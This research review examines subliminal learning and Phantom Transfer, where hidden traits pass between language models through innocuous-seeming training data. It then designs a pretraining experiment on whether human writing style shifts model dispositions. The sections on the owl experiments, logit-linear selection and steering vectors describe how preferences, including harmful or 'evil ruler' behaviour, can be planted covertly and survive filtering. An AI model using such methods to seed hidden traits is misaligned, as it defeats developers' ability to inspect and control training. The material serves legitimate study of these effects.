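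The easiest prediction to test for styles comes from Graham and colleagues, who put five training examples in the original GPT-4.1's prompt and asked it about other subjects. Its answers indicated the direction in which fine-tuning would move it, though usually not how far, and fine-tuning sometimes produced a shift when the examples in the prompt had not. Researchers could do the same with a neutral text written in a dozen styles, recording the expected shift for each style before fine-tuning. None of these studies has done this with texts that differ only in function words, punctuation and rhythm.

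## Judging whether subliminal learning applies to human text

In many of these experiments, a language model wrote or rewrote the training text, so it may have passed on its own traits. Subliminal learning occurs when one model passes a trait to another through training data that has no meaningful connection to the trait. If people could pass on traits this way, their use of commas and function words might change a model's behaviour even if the model had never learned what kind of person writes like that.

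### A love of owls in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model, the "teacher", that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in a strict format. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the "student", on these answers, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls over 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without the owl-loving teacher, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*.

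Any fine-tuning can shift a model's answers, so Cloud and colleagues also trained a control student on numbers from the same model without the owl instruction. They looked for hidden references to the trait, but neither they nor language models could reliably find any. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees. It appeared with a teacher that gave harmful answers too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Computer code and mathematical reasoning could also carry traits.

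The effect usually disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier weights. So the numbers don't seem to mean "owl" to language models in general. The version published in Nature, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), describes the condition slightly more broadly, as having the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

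### Why shared weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher model and a student model start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher slightly. If the student takes one small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, it also moves towards the teacher in general.

A toy model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows how this works. Its answer to a number question is $u+2v$, and its enthusiasm for owls is $3u$. Both weights start at 1. Training the teacher to like owls raises $u$ to 1.1, which also raises the teacher's answer from 3 to 3.1. The student starts with both weights at 1 and trains to give the answer 3.1. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the answer, so a small step might raise $u$ by 0.01 and $v$ by 0.02. The student's enthusiasm for owls then rises from 3 to 3.03,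 although its training data contained only a number.

The same reasoning works for a large network. Let $a$ be the teacher's change in weights, and let $J$ record how strongly each output on the training data depends on each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Ja$. With squared error, a training step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by $\Delta\theta=\eta J^{\top}Ja$. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by $a$:

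$$a\cdot\Delta\theta=\eta\,\lVert Ja\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training data. If the teacher's change had no effect on those outputs, the step moves the student neither toward nor away from the teacher.

The argument fails if $J$ differs between the two models. If another model computed its number answer as $2v-u$, a step towards a higher number would lower $u$ and so reduce that model's enthusiasm for owls. In real networks, different starting weights can reverse such side effects.

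A human author isn't a slightly adjusted copy of the model, so there is no $a$. Training on an anxious person's recipes might move the model towards anxious behaviour, away from it or neither, and the theorem doesn't determine which. It gives no reason to expect dispositions to transfer from human text, but it doesn't rule this out.

Even between models, the theorem only partly explains subliminal learning. It covers one small training step, while the experiments used many. The teacher model's preference for owls also came from an instruction rather than changed weights. Nature Asia reports that the researchers consider the mechanism unclear and the traits they tested simplistic.

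### Ordinary answers that cross model families

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced a similar effect in unrelated models by using ordinary text instead of numbers. They told Gemma 3 12B to answer everyday questions concisely and with positive sentiment towards a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They removed answers that mentioned the target or related words, then any in which another model detected positive sentiment towards it. The remaining answers look harmless, such as one that explains an API as "A software intermediary."

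The researchers fine-tuned other models on these answers and asked them 50 versions of "Name your favourite ...". After training on the pro-Reagan data, Qwen3 14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 74%. Gemma 4 12B, from the same family as the teacher, named him only 6% of the time. Qwen3 and Llama both scored 0% after training on answers that Gemma had written without the instruction.

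Since Qwen and Llama don't share Gemma's weights, the theorem cannot explain these results. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations in pretraining between the target and subtle patterns of wording and framing. Consistent with this, they found that training on answers to very open-ended questions, which leave more room for such patterns, made the student name its target over 50% of the time, compared with under 20% for moderately open-ended ones.

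Some of the patterns are easy to recognise. In the pro-UK data, a list of party supplies included "bin liners", and a message of sympathy began "Oh, love, how dreadful." A stricter filter removed these two answers, but the students still acquired the preference. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) computed an average embedding for each dataset and looked for the words closest to it. For GPT-4.1's pro-UK answers, these included "telly", "bloke" and "Mum". For Gemma's, they included "Antiques", "Literary" and "Pub". GPT-4.1 seems to have expressed the preference partly through British vocabulary, and Gemma more through subject matter.

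Phantom Transfer is therefore not purely an effect of style. When Draganov and colleagues had another model paraphrase every answer, the average rate at which GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini named the four targets fell from 58% to 36%. The rest of the effect could come from content, or from style that remained after paraphrasing.

British people also write "bin liners", so training a model on their party tips might make it slightly fonder of Britain. The effect would probably be weaker than in the experiments, because Gemma was told to favour the UK in every answer, while a British person explaining an API usually has no such aim. In these experiments, 2,000 biased answers among 5,000 had about as much effect as 4,000 among 10,000. If the same is true of human text, the effect of worried writers depends on their share of the training data rather than the total amount they write.

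### Hidden effects in text that already exists

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, produced hidden effects without having a teacher write anything. They took an existing collection of prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and selected the pairs that best fitted an instruction such as "You really love owls." For a prompt $p$, preferred answer $r^+$, rejected answer $r^-$ and instruction $s$, the score is

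$$w=\log\frac{P(r^+\mid p,s)}{P(r^-\mid p,s)}-\log\frac{P(r^+\mid p)}{P(r^-\mid p)}$$

Suppose the prompt asks how to keep mice out of a shed, and neither answer mentions owls. The model assigns the preferred answer twice the probability of the rejected one without the instruction, and three times with it. The score is $\ln 3-\ln 2=0.41$, so the pair fits the instruction slightly. If the ratio had fallen from four to two, the score would be −0.69 and the researchers would discard the pair.

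The method is called logit-linear selection because it treats an instruction's effect on log probabilities as roughly linear. Each text has a small component, positive or negative, in the "owl" direction. Individually harmless examples can have a clear effect together, because the owl components of the selected pairs add up while random components partly cancel. Suppose every selected pair contributes 0.01 in the owl direction, and plus or minus 1 at random in some other direction. After $n$ pairs, the owl component is $0.01n$, while the random one is typically about $\sqrt n$. With 100 pairs these are 1 and 10, but with a million they are 10,000 and 1,000.

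*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes the experiments. OLMo 2 7B scored pairs from a standard dataset for training helpful assistants. The researchers kept the top tenth, removed examples directly related to the instruction, and fine-tuned models on the rest. The aims included making a model mention an animal, answer in another language after training only on English, or behave like an evil ruler. When asked about budgeting, one trained model warned of "the elephant in the bushes". The selected data also worked on models from other families, which suggests different models represent texts in similar ways.

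Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, produced the owl effect with pairs from Stack Exchange and from a dataset of Reddit comments. People wrote those answers, so human text can carry a hidden preference for owls. The writers didn't need to like owls, because the preference came from the model that selected the pairs. In this test, the same small model was also the student.

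Taking texts from one group of writers is also a way of selecting texts, though a much weaker one. Suppose we score texts for the instruction "You are a worrier", and the scores follow a normal distribution. The top tenth of texts average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the score correlates at 0.1 with how much the writers worry, texts by the more worried half of writers average only 0.08 standard deviations above the mean, about a twentieth as much. A large enough collection of their texts might still affect a model, but in pretraining the model also learns from the calmer half, whose texts average 0.08 standard deviations below the mean.

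Ordinary text also has no rejected answers. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to work less well on such data, because the examples tend to be less diverse. Since the score depends on the whole text, worried people's writing might score highly because it discusses illness, regardless of its style.

### The dispute over mechanism

Most experiments on open-weight models have used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. The adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each table of weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026) that transfer was strongest at middle ranks, weaker at low and high ones, and absent when they fine-tuned all the weights.

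The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. One version of Qwen2.5, trained with its default system prompt on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the same prompt. With an empty system prompt, it did so only 12.9% of the time, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. This is at most a weak form of disposition transfer, because the preference hardly appears in other contexts.

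In November, Feng and colleagues found that the pattern across ranks came from using the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at every rank. Low ranks need larger steps, and with the best learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. Full fine-tuning also worked well with 500,000 different lists, but repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect as adding new lists.

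Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer, so their results show what is possible rather than what is typical. Still, they refute the claim that subliminal learning needs LoRA. The absence of LoRA therefore isn't enough reason to dismiss subliminal learning in pretraining, which changes all the weights and uses enormous amounts of varied data.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a more specific mechanism, in which the student learns a steering vector from the teacher's outputs. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The average change in the teacher's activations when it was told to love an animal pointed in a similar direction to the change in the student's activations after training. Removing the teacher's vector while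 it wrote the student's training data prevented nearly all of the transfer, and undoing the student's change along its own vector removed over half of the acquired preference.

This could explain why the numbers work only for related models. Adding an "owl" vector makes a model talk about owls, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in ways that differ between models. A student with the same weights can best reproduce these side effects by learning the vector, which also makes it prefer owls. This explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the vector directly did not make the model prefer the animal, and neither did training on the numbers.

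Part of this account needs revision. Blank and colleagues held that subliminal learning requires both low-rank training and an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, but Feng and colleagues got transfer without either when they used enough different examples. Steering vectors also don't easily explain Phantom Transfer. When Draganov and colleagues used a steering vector to make Gemma's answers openly favour the target, the students usually acquired less of the preference from them than from the subtler answers.

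Training data can contain evidence of a trait, in a form the model could use, without training passing the trait on to the student. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the instruction that made number lists most probable. In 18 of 20 attempts, their method found one that named the right animal. It also identified the trait in some datasets that had not changed the student.

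These lists also provide much stronger evidence than ordinary style does. Qwen's average loss on them was 0.516 with its default prompt and 0.410 with the teacher's instruction. If these figures are nats per token, as seems likely, knowing the instruction improved prediction by about 0.1 nats per token. In the earlier example of two types of writer who use "the" at slightly different rates, knowing the type improved prediction by about 0.00006 nats per word. Fifty independent differences of that size would improve it by only 0.003 nats per word.

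### Two routes

The first route through which training data could change a model's dispositions is a learned association between a style and a kind of person, as in the persona explanation. Human text can supply everything this requires. In lecture notes on logit-linear selection, Syla and Li (2026) describe such effects as amplifying tendencies a model already has, which fits this route well.

Association should work across model families, as Phantom Transfer did, because different models learn from similar human writing. But the associations may be stereotypes, and small differences in style are weak evidence of who is writing.

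The second route is coupling through shared weights, where the same weights affect both the training text and the trait. The text doesn't have to resemble anything an owl lover would write, and the student doesn't have to detect the trait in it. People cannot influence a model this way, but a chatbot that edits their writing might. Jürß and Liò cite a study in which a teacher's preference survived in faithful paraphrases, even when the text contradicted it. If researchers fine-tune another copy of a chatbot's model on letters the chatbot has polished, they could mistake the chatbot's traits for the letter writers'.

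A model pretrained from new random weights has no such link to the chatbots whose text is on the web, unless its behaviour matches theirs closely enough. It also starts with no learned associations, so any effect of human style on its dispositions would have to develop as it learns which people write in which styles.

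## Designing a test for pretraining

Most of the experiments on style fine-tuned a finished model on a small dataset written in one voice. In pretraining, a model learns from millions of authors, so it can learn to write like each of them depending on the context. Developers then train it further as an assistant, which largely determines its default behaviour.

Models readily learn to behave differently for different sources. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of training. The model then answered 60.9% of commonsense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Training with scrambled addresses also worked, so the benefit came mainly from grouping documents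 by source. Writing style could act as a similar but weaker label. A model could then learn what worried people choose, but make those choices only when the prompt is written in a worried style.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found activation directions for traits such as rudeness and sycophancy within the first 0.22% of one model's pretraining. Adding these early directions to the finished assistant still changed its behaviour. Assistant training therefore seems to adjust traits the model already learned in pretraining.

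The Assistant may also inherit more from some people than from others. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on stories in which helpful characters abruptly mention bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters mention crows. The Assistant picked up the bee habit more often than the crow habit. If pretraining works similarly, authors who write like an assistant could have a disproportionate influence on its defaults.

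### What pretraining studies have varied

Observational evidence cannot separate the effect of style from the effect of content. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.91 between the political stance of one base model's training data and the model's stance. But the training documents state political opinions, and the data come from a single model family.

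Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the mix of authors directly in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, adding 4chan posts to make up between 0 and 25% of the data. More 4chan text made the models' output more toxic, but also made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards. 4chan users differ from other writers in what they say as well as how they say it, so this experiment also can't isolate the effect of style.

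Content had the largest effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data in which about 1% was synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems. These models chose the harmful option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for models trained without those documents. After both groups received the same assistant training, the rates were 9% and 34%.

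### Three predictions

Suppose a question has a cautious answer and a bold one. A model that predicts words by averaging over the kinds of author who might be writing will treat both answers the same way. Three predictions differ about what happens when one group of authors writes more of the training text.

- No change: the model learns the group's style, but its answers stay the same.
- Average author: its default answers move towards the group's. If the group gives the cautious answer 12 points more often than other authors, and its share of the text rises from 5% to 30%, the default rises by $0.25\times12=3$ points.
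- Matching style: its answers move only when the prompt is written in the group's style.

The average should cover only authors who are plausible given the prompt. If it covered the whole corpus, 1% of the text could move an answer by at most one percentage point. Tice and colleagues' documents about AI systems made up that share of the text, but they moved answers to questions about AI systems by 36 points.

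### Choosing a trait and collecting texts

First language is a good trait to start with because its markers are strong, and if strong markers don't affect a model's choices, weak ones probably won't either. Missing articles can reveal a Russian speaker within a page or two, whereas in the earlier calculation it took about 4,000 words to separate two types of writer using fifty overlapping features. For most of their pretraining, Tice and colleagues' models processed at most 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words. Such a model might never process enough of one worrier's text at once to infer that the writer worries.

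Existing labelled collections are small. *Who Writes What* (2025) uses texts by 2,569 people labelled by language background, proficiency, field of study and sex, but only 73 of them are native English speakers. Researchers would need to recruit many more writers or find forums where people state their first language.

The writers should explain the same neutral subjects, such as how to mend a puncture, and then answer the questions that will later be used to test the models. Each group's answers show which way a model's answers should shift if it absorbs that group's traits. Other people should guess how each group would answer. The questions they guess wrong are especially useful, because they distinguish the group's real dispositions from a stereotype.

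A model cannot learn what Russian speakers think about money from instructions for mending a puncture. It has to learn the link between their writing style and their opinions from other texts in the corpus, in which Russian speakers give their opinions in English. This background text should be the same in every arm (experimental condition), except that one extra arm could leave the opinion texts out. If the effect depends on learned association, it should disappear in that arm.

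### Crossing style with content

The main experiment has four arms, which differ only in the texts added to the background.

| | Content from Russian speakers | Content from native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Russian speakers' style | A | B |
| Native speakers' style | C | D |

If each letter stands for the average score of the models in that arm, the effects are

$$\text{style}=\frac{(A+B)-(C+D)}{2},\qquad \text{content}=\frac{(A+C)-(B+D)}{2}$$

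Retelling is the most natural way to make the texts. A Russian speaker reads a native speaker's instructions, puts them away and explains the job in their own English. A native speaker does the same with a Russian speaker's instructions. Another member of the author's group must also retell the texts for A and D, or only half of the arms would contain retold texts.

A quarter of a 20-billion-token corpus is five billion tokens, which is more than people could rewrite. Language models would have to do most of the rewriting, with a smaller human-written version as a check.

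A model that rewrites text can leave traces of its own preferences in it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. After training on the paraphrases, another copy of the model named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on neutral paraphrases. The effect was 11 points for eagles and under 4 for the other three animals. Blank and colleagues got a similar result with tigers and Llama 3.1 8B, using a stricter filter.

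Researchers should therefore use several rewriting models unrelated to the model they are training, and have each one rewrite the same share of the text in every arm. Using unrelated models reduces the risk that the trained model will pick up a rewriter's own traits, but does not remove it, since Phantom Transfer reported transfer between model families. The instructions should name features, such as leaving out one in ten articles ("a," "an" or "the"), and not the group being imitated, because a model told to write like a Russian might add attitudes it associates with Russians.

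Rewriters can also fail to reproduce the style. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) used four methods to make Qwen 3 32B imitate 50 bloggers. With every method, the imitations were less similar to the target blogger's writing, as measured by LUAR, than real posts by other bloggers were. The test should therefore check that a function-word classifier separates the rewritten styles about as well as it separates the originals.

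The test should check whether another classifier can identify the original group from content words alone, and whether human readers can identify it from plain paraphrases. If either does better than chance, the content still reveals the trait.

Two further comparisons show the effect of unrelated differences between authors. One uses random groups of authors, matched to the real groups in number of people and amount of text. The other uses a placebo trait, such as whether a writer's software produces straight or curly apostrophes. A model can easily learn this difference, but it should hardly affect decisions about money.

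The main arms should have no author labels. This experiment relies on the model inferring hidden properties from short prompts, and *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels placed before documents can make a model worse at this. An optional arm could put the writer's first language after each text. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), models trained with labels in that position learned to predict them. If learning to predict the writer's first language also made the shift in answers larger, that would support the association explanation.

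### Training from scratch or from a base model

All arms should use the same number of tokens, with the group's style in, say, 5%, 15% and 25% of them. If the average-author prediction is right, the shift should grow in proportion to that share. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so their models with more 4chan text also trained for longer. Replacing one group's texts with the other's keeps the training length the same.

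Small models make it practical to repeat runs. Each of Li and colleagues' runs took up to 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 190 chip-hours. Seven runs in each of four arms would take about 5,400 chip-hours at one share. The same design would take 560,000 chip-hours if each run took 20,000, as Tice and colleagues' did.

Continuing to pretrain an existing base model takes even less compute. Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents only near the end of training gave most of the benefit. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found that short first-person moral reflections, inserted into about 10% of documents, reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas when they were spread through all of pretraining but not when they were added only at the end.

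The improvement over ordinary pretraining was also greater for a larger model trained on more data. It was about 2 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and 18 points for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. Each condition had only one run, so some of that difference could be chance. Still, a null result from a small experiment, or one done late in training, would not rule out an effect in full-scale pretraining.

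### Measuring choices instead of style

The test should use questions whose answers cannot show writing style, such as whether to take a sure $50 or a 60% chance of $100, whether to agree with a survey statement, or whether to lend a stranger a bicycle. Researchers can label the options A and B, compare the probabilities the model gives to the two letters, and swap the options half of the time.

Each model faces these questions in three conditions:

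1. The question alone, in standard English.
2. The same question after a neutral passage in the group's style, and again after the passage in the other style.
3. The question alone after assistant training, with identical training data in every arm.

A base model has no single default belief. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) found that in six of ten models, the belief chosen most often depended on the setting (an ordinary person, an assistant or no instruction). The test should therefore include the neutral questions in all three settings.

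Assistant training could hide a real effect. Minder and colleagues' reflections reduced risky choices only when the assistant training data matched the pretrained persona. Assistant training could also exaggerate an effect, since *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that it can amplify an imbalance of opinions in the data. Testing the model before and after assistant training helps separate these cases. A second set of assistant data, retold by Russian speakers, would show whether such a match matters here.

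Researchers can interpret a null result only if they know the model learned to recognise the style. A simple check, related to the proposal in *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, is to measure how well the model predicts a new text by a Russian speaker after a passage in each style. If the matching passage doesn't improve prediction, the model may never have learned the distinction, and the test provides little evidence about disposition transfer. A probe would be a second check.

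### Drift that looks like transfer

Training on almost any text changes a model's answers. Suppose researchers train models on the styles of three groups, each of which shows some disposition more than other people do. The invented figures below are changes in points from a common baseline.

| Trained on the style of | Caution | Trust | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, known for caution | +4 | +2 | +3 |
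| Group 2, known for trust | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Group 3, known for tradition | +2 | 0 | +1 |

Someone who trained only the first model and measured only caution would report a transfer of 4 points. But that model rose on everything, and every model rose on caution. A simple model separates these effects:

$$y_{ij}=\mu+r_i+c_j+\gamma\,[i=j]+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $r_i$ is how much model $i$ rises on every disposition, $c_j$ is how much disposition $j$ rises in every model, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. Transfer is $\gamma$, the extra rise where the training group and the disposition match. In a complete table like this one, $\gamma$ is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells. Both averages are 2, so $\gamma$ is 0 and the table shows no sign of transfer.

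One researcher used this method to study subliminal learning in PolyPythias, a collection of small models in several sizes. Models of the same size differ only in their random starting weights and the order and grouping of their training data. The researcher trained 410-million-parameter models on preference data selected to favour business, politics or entertainment, and estimated $\gamma$ at 0.15, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.24. The interval is probably too narrow, because the researcher counted each output as a separate data point but trained only one model per topic.

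A follow-up across five starting points found that the entertainment trait transferred largely in models 3 and 4. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) identified numbers 3 and 4 at this size as the only outliers in the collection, with sudden spikes in their training loss. If the numbering is the same, the apparent subliminal learning may be a peculiarity of these two unstable runs.

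### How many runs

Each training run counts as one replicate, however many questions are used to score it. If the average score varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt2\approx2.8$ points. A gap of 3 points or more would then appear by chance 29% of the time. Treating the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions as independent would make the same gap look highly significant.

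Tice and colleagues trained one model per arm, and their error bars reflect only variation between prompt wordings. The fall they measured from 45% to 9% is too large to be ordinary variation of this kind. The rise from 45% to 51% after adding documents about misbehaving AI systems is less certain, and it did not appear in a second set of questions.

To detect a difference of $\delta$ between two arms with 80% power, so that a real effect of that size would be significant four times out of five, the number of runs per arm is about

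$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. With $\sigma=2$ and $\delta=3$, this gives 6.97, or about 7 runs per arm. A more exact calculation, which allows for estimating $\sigma$ from so few runs, gives 8.

The four-arm design is more efficient for the main question because it estimates the style effect by comparing two arms with the other two. By the same formula, 7 runs per arm can detect a style effect of 2.1 points. Testing whether the style effect differs by 3 points between the two kinds of content would take about 14 runs per arm.

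These numbers depend heavily on $\sigma$. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model, estimates that detecting an effect of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs per arm, and detecting one of 3.2 points about 40. Those figures imply a standard deviation of just over 5 points. They rest on only three runs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times that estimate.

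Researchers can get a better estimate without training new models by testing their questions on the PolyPythias models, which include ten training runs at each of five sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues found that overall accuracy was mostly stable across runs, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate (a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Measures of gender bias varied much more, which they attribute to unreliable tests. A disposition score should therefore average the results of many questions.

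Repeated runs should differ in both starting weights and data order. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), changing both gave a standard deviation of 0.0082 in the loss, while changing only the weights gave 0.0076 and changing only the order gave 0.0072. Since either change alone produces most of the variation, using the same starting weights in every arm may do little to reduce the number of runs needed.

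### What each result would mean

Here a shift means a style effect in the direction of the group's real answers.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| No shift, and the model cannot recognise the style | The experiment did not test disposition transfer |
| No shift, although the model recognises the style | No change, or an effect too small to detect |
| Shift only after a passage in the group's style | The model infers the author, but its defaults stay the same |
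| Shift on neutral questions that grows with the group's share, then disappears after assistant training | The default follows the average author until assistant training replaces it |
| Shift on neutral questions before and after assistant training | Disposition transfer that could reach users |
| Shift only after assistant training | The training has selected a persona close to the group |
| Shift towards other people's guesses, away from the group's real answers | The model has learned a stereotype |
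| Effect of content but not of style | The supposedly neutral texts still reveal attitudes |
| Similar shift with random groups or the placebo trait | Ordinary drift |
| Shift with model-written texts but not human ones | The rewriting models' own traits, or an exaggerated style |

Researchers should choose the questions, the main comparison and the rule for excluding failed runs before training. Otherwise, with three conditions, several shares and dozens of questions, some combination will by chance look like transfer.

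### Tracing an effect to its authors

If a shift appears, data attribution could suggest which authors caused it. The direct method is to retrain without each author in turn, which is far too expensive. Influence functions, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) reviews, estimate the result from a single trained model. For a group of texts $G$ in a corpus of $N$ texts, the estimated effect of removing them is

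$$\Delta f\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z\in G}\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

Here $f$ is the model's preference for the cautious answer, and $\nabla f$ is how much that preference changes with each weight. $\nabla L(z)$ is how much the loss on text $z$ changes with each weight, and $H$ measures how sharply the average loss over the corpus rises when the weights change. Adding up the scores by author would show whether the shift comes from the whole group or from a few unusual people.

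This method could mislead a study of style. Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) warn in *Concept Influence* that influence scores based on single test examples can be higher for texts with similar syntax than for texts with similar meaning. A Russian speaker's instructions could score highly only because their grammar resembles the question's. Kowal and colleagues instead trace influence on a direction in the model's activations. In this test, that direction could represent caution.

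Even good attribution scores are only estimates. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which applies attribution to models trained on tabular data, treats the scores as hypotheses to test by retraining. The equivalent test here would remove text by the highest-scoring authors from one set of runs and the same amount of text by random authors from another. If the scores are right, the shift should shrink much more in the first set.
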